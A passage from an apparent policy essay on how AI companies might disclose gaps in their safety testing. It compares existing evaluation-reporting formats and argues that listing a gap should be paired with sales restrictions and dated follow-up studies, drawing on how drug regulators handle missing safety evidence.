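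The same exercise would help the company find rows for its table. The company might claim that the assistant works safely without supervision, on the grounds that it completed 200 tasks without harm. The warrant, that customers' tasks resemble those 200, is false for any task longer than four hours. But the diagrams take work, and for the GPT-5 card, three people spent about ten hours in meetings just to agree on the claims.

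| Format | What the company tested | Why safety might differ | Restriction | Study and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Tests, scores and languages | Footnotes only | Footnotes only | Footnotes only |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results | A "main caveat" for each test | No set place | No set place |
| Audit Cards | Tests, access and resources | Assumptions and limitations | No set place | When testers will repeat the test |
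| Claim diagrams | Grounds | A weak or missing warrant | No set place | No set place |

None of the four has a set place for the restriction, probably because their designers wanted to improve test reporting rather than control how products are used. The hospital label comes closer, since it states which patients are eligible. A developer could add the table to its system card and use an Audit Card to document the tests behind it.

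### Would a long list hide the important gap?

A company that tried to list every gap in its safety tests could easily produce 200 rows, and readers might miss an important one, such as a gap concerning teenagers. The European Medicines Agency shortened its lists for drugs partly for this reason.

A company can list the gaps that lead to a restriction or a study in a short table, with the most serious first, and put everything else in an annex. Evaluation Cards already do something similar by giving non-specialists a single main caveat for each test. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said people in policy needed clear takeaways because they had little time. Dhar and colleagues add that a short card should appear wherever people get the model, because developers often bury details in appendices.

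Somebody has to choose which gaps go in the short table, and the company has an interest in choosing mild ones. An outside evaluator should therefore be able to add a row that the company must print even if it disagrees.

### Does admitting a gap become permission to release?

Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something, however incomplete. For example, a developer could write "not tested with under-18s", sell its AI assistant to schools anyway, and point to that statement when a parent complains.

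This objection holds for a list that contains only gaps, but not for one that also restricts sales. If the company can't sell to schools until it has tested teenagers, it has a reason to run the study, and pupils don't bear the risk in the meantime. Missing the date should also have a consequence. The company could commit to switching off Portuguese if it hasn't published the results by 31 May, and customers could write that into their contracts.

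Medicine also allows companies to sell drugs with known gaps in their safety evidence, so a drug's list of missing information is in a sense part of its licence. Regulators accept these gaps when they judge that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, including the risk from what is still unknown. An AI company makes that judgement about its own product. This may be reasonable when the gap is an untested language or a four-hour limit, because restricting use can contain the harm while the study runs. If nobody has checked whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, listing that gap in a table is no substitute for testing the model before release.
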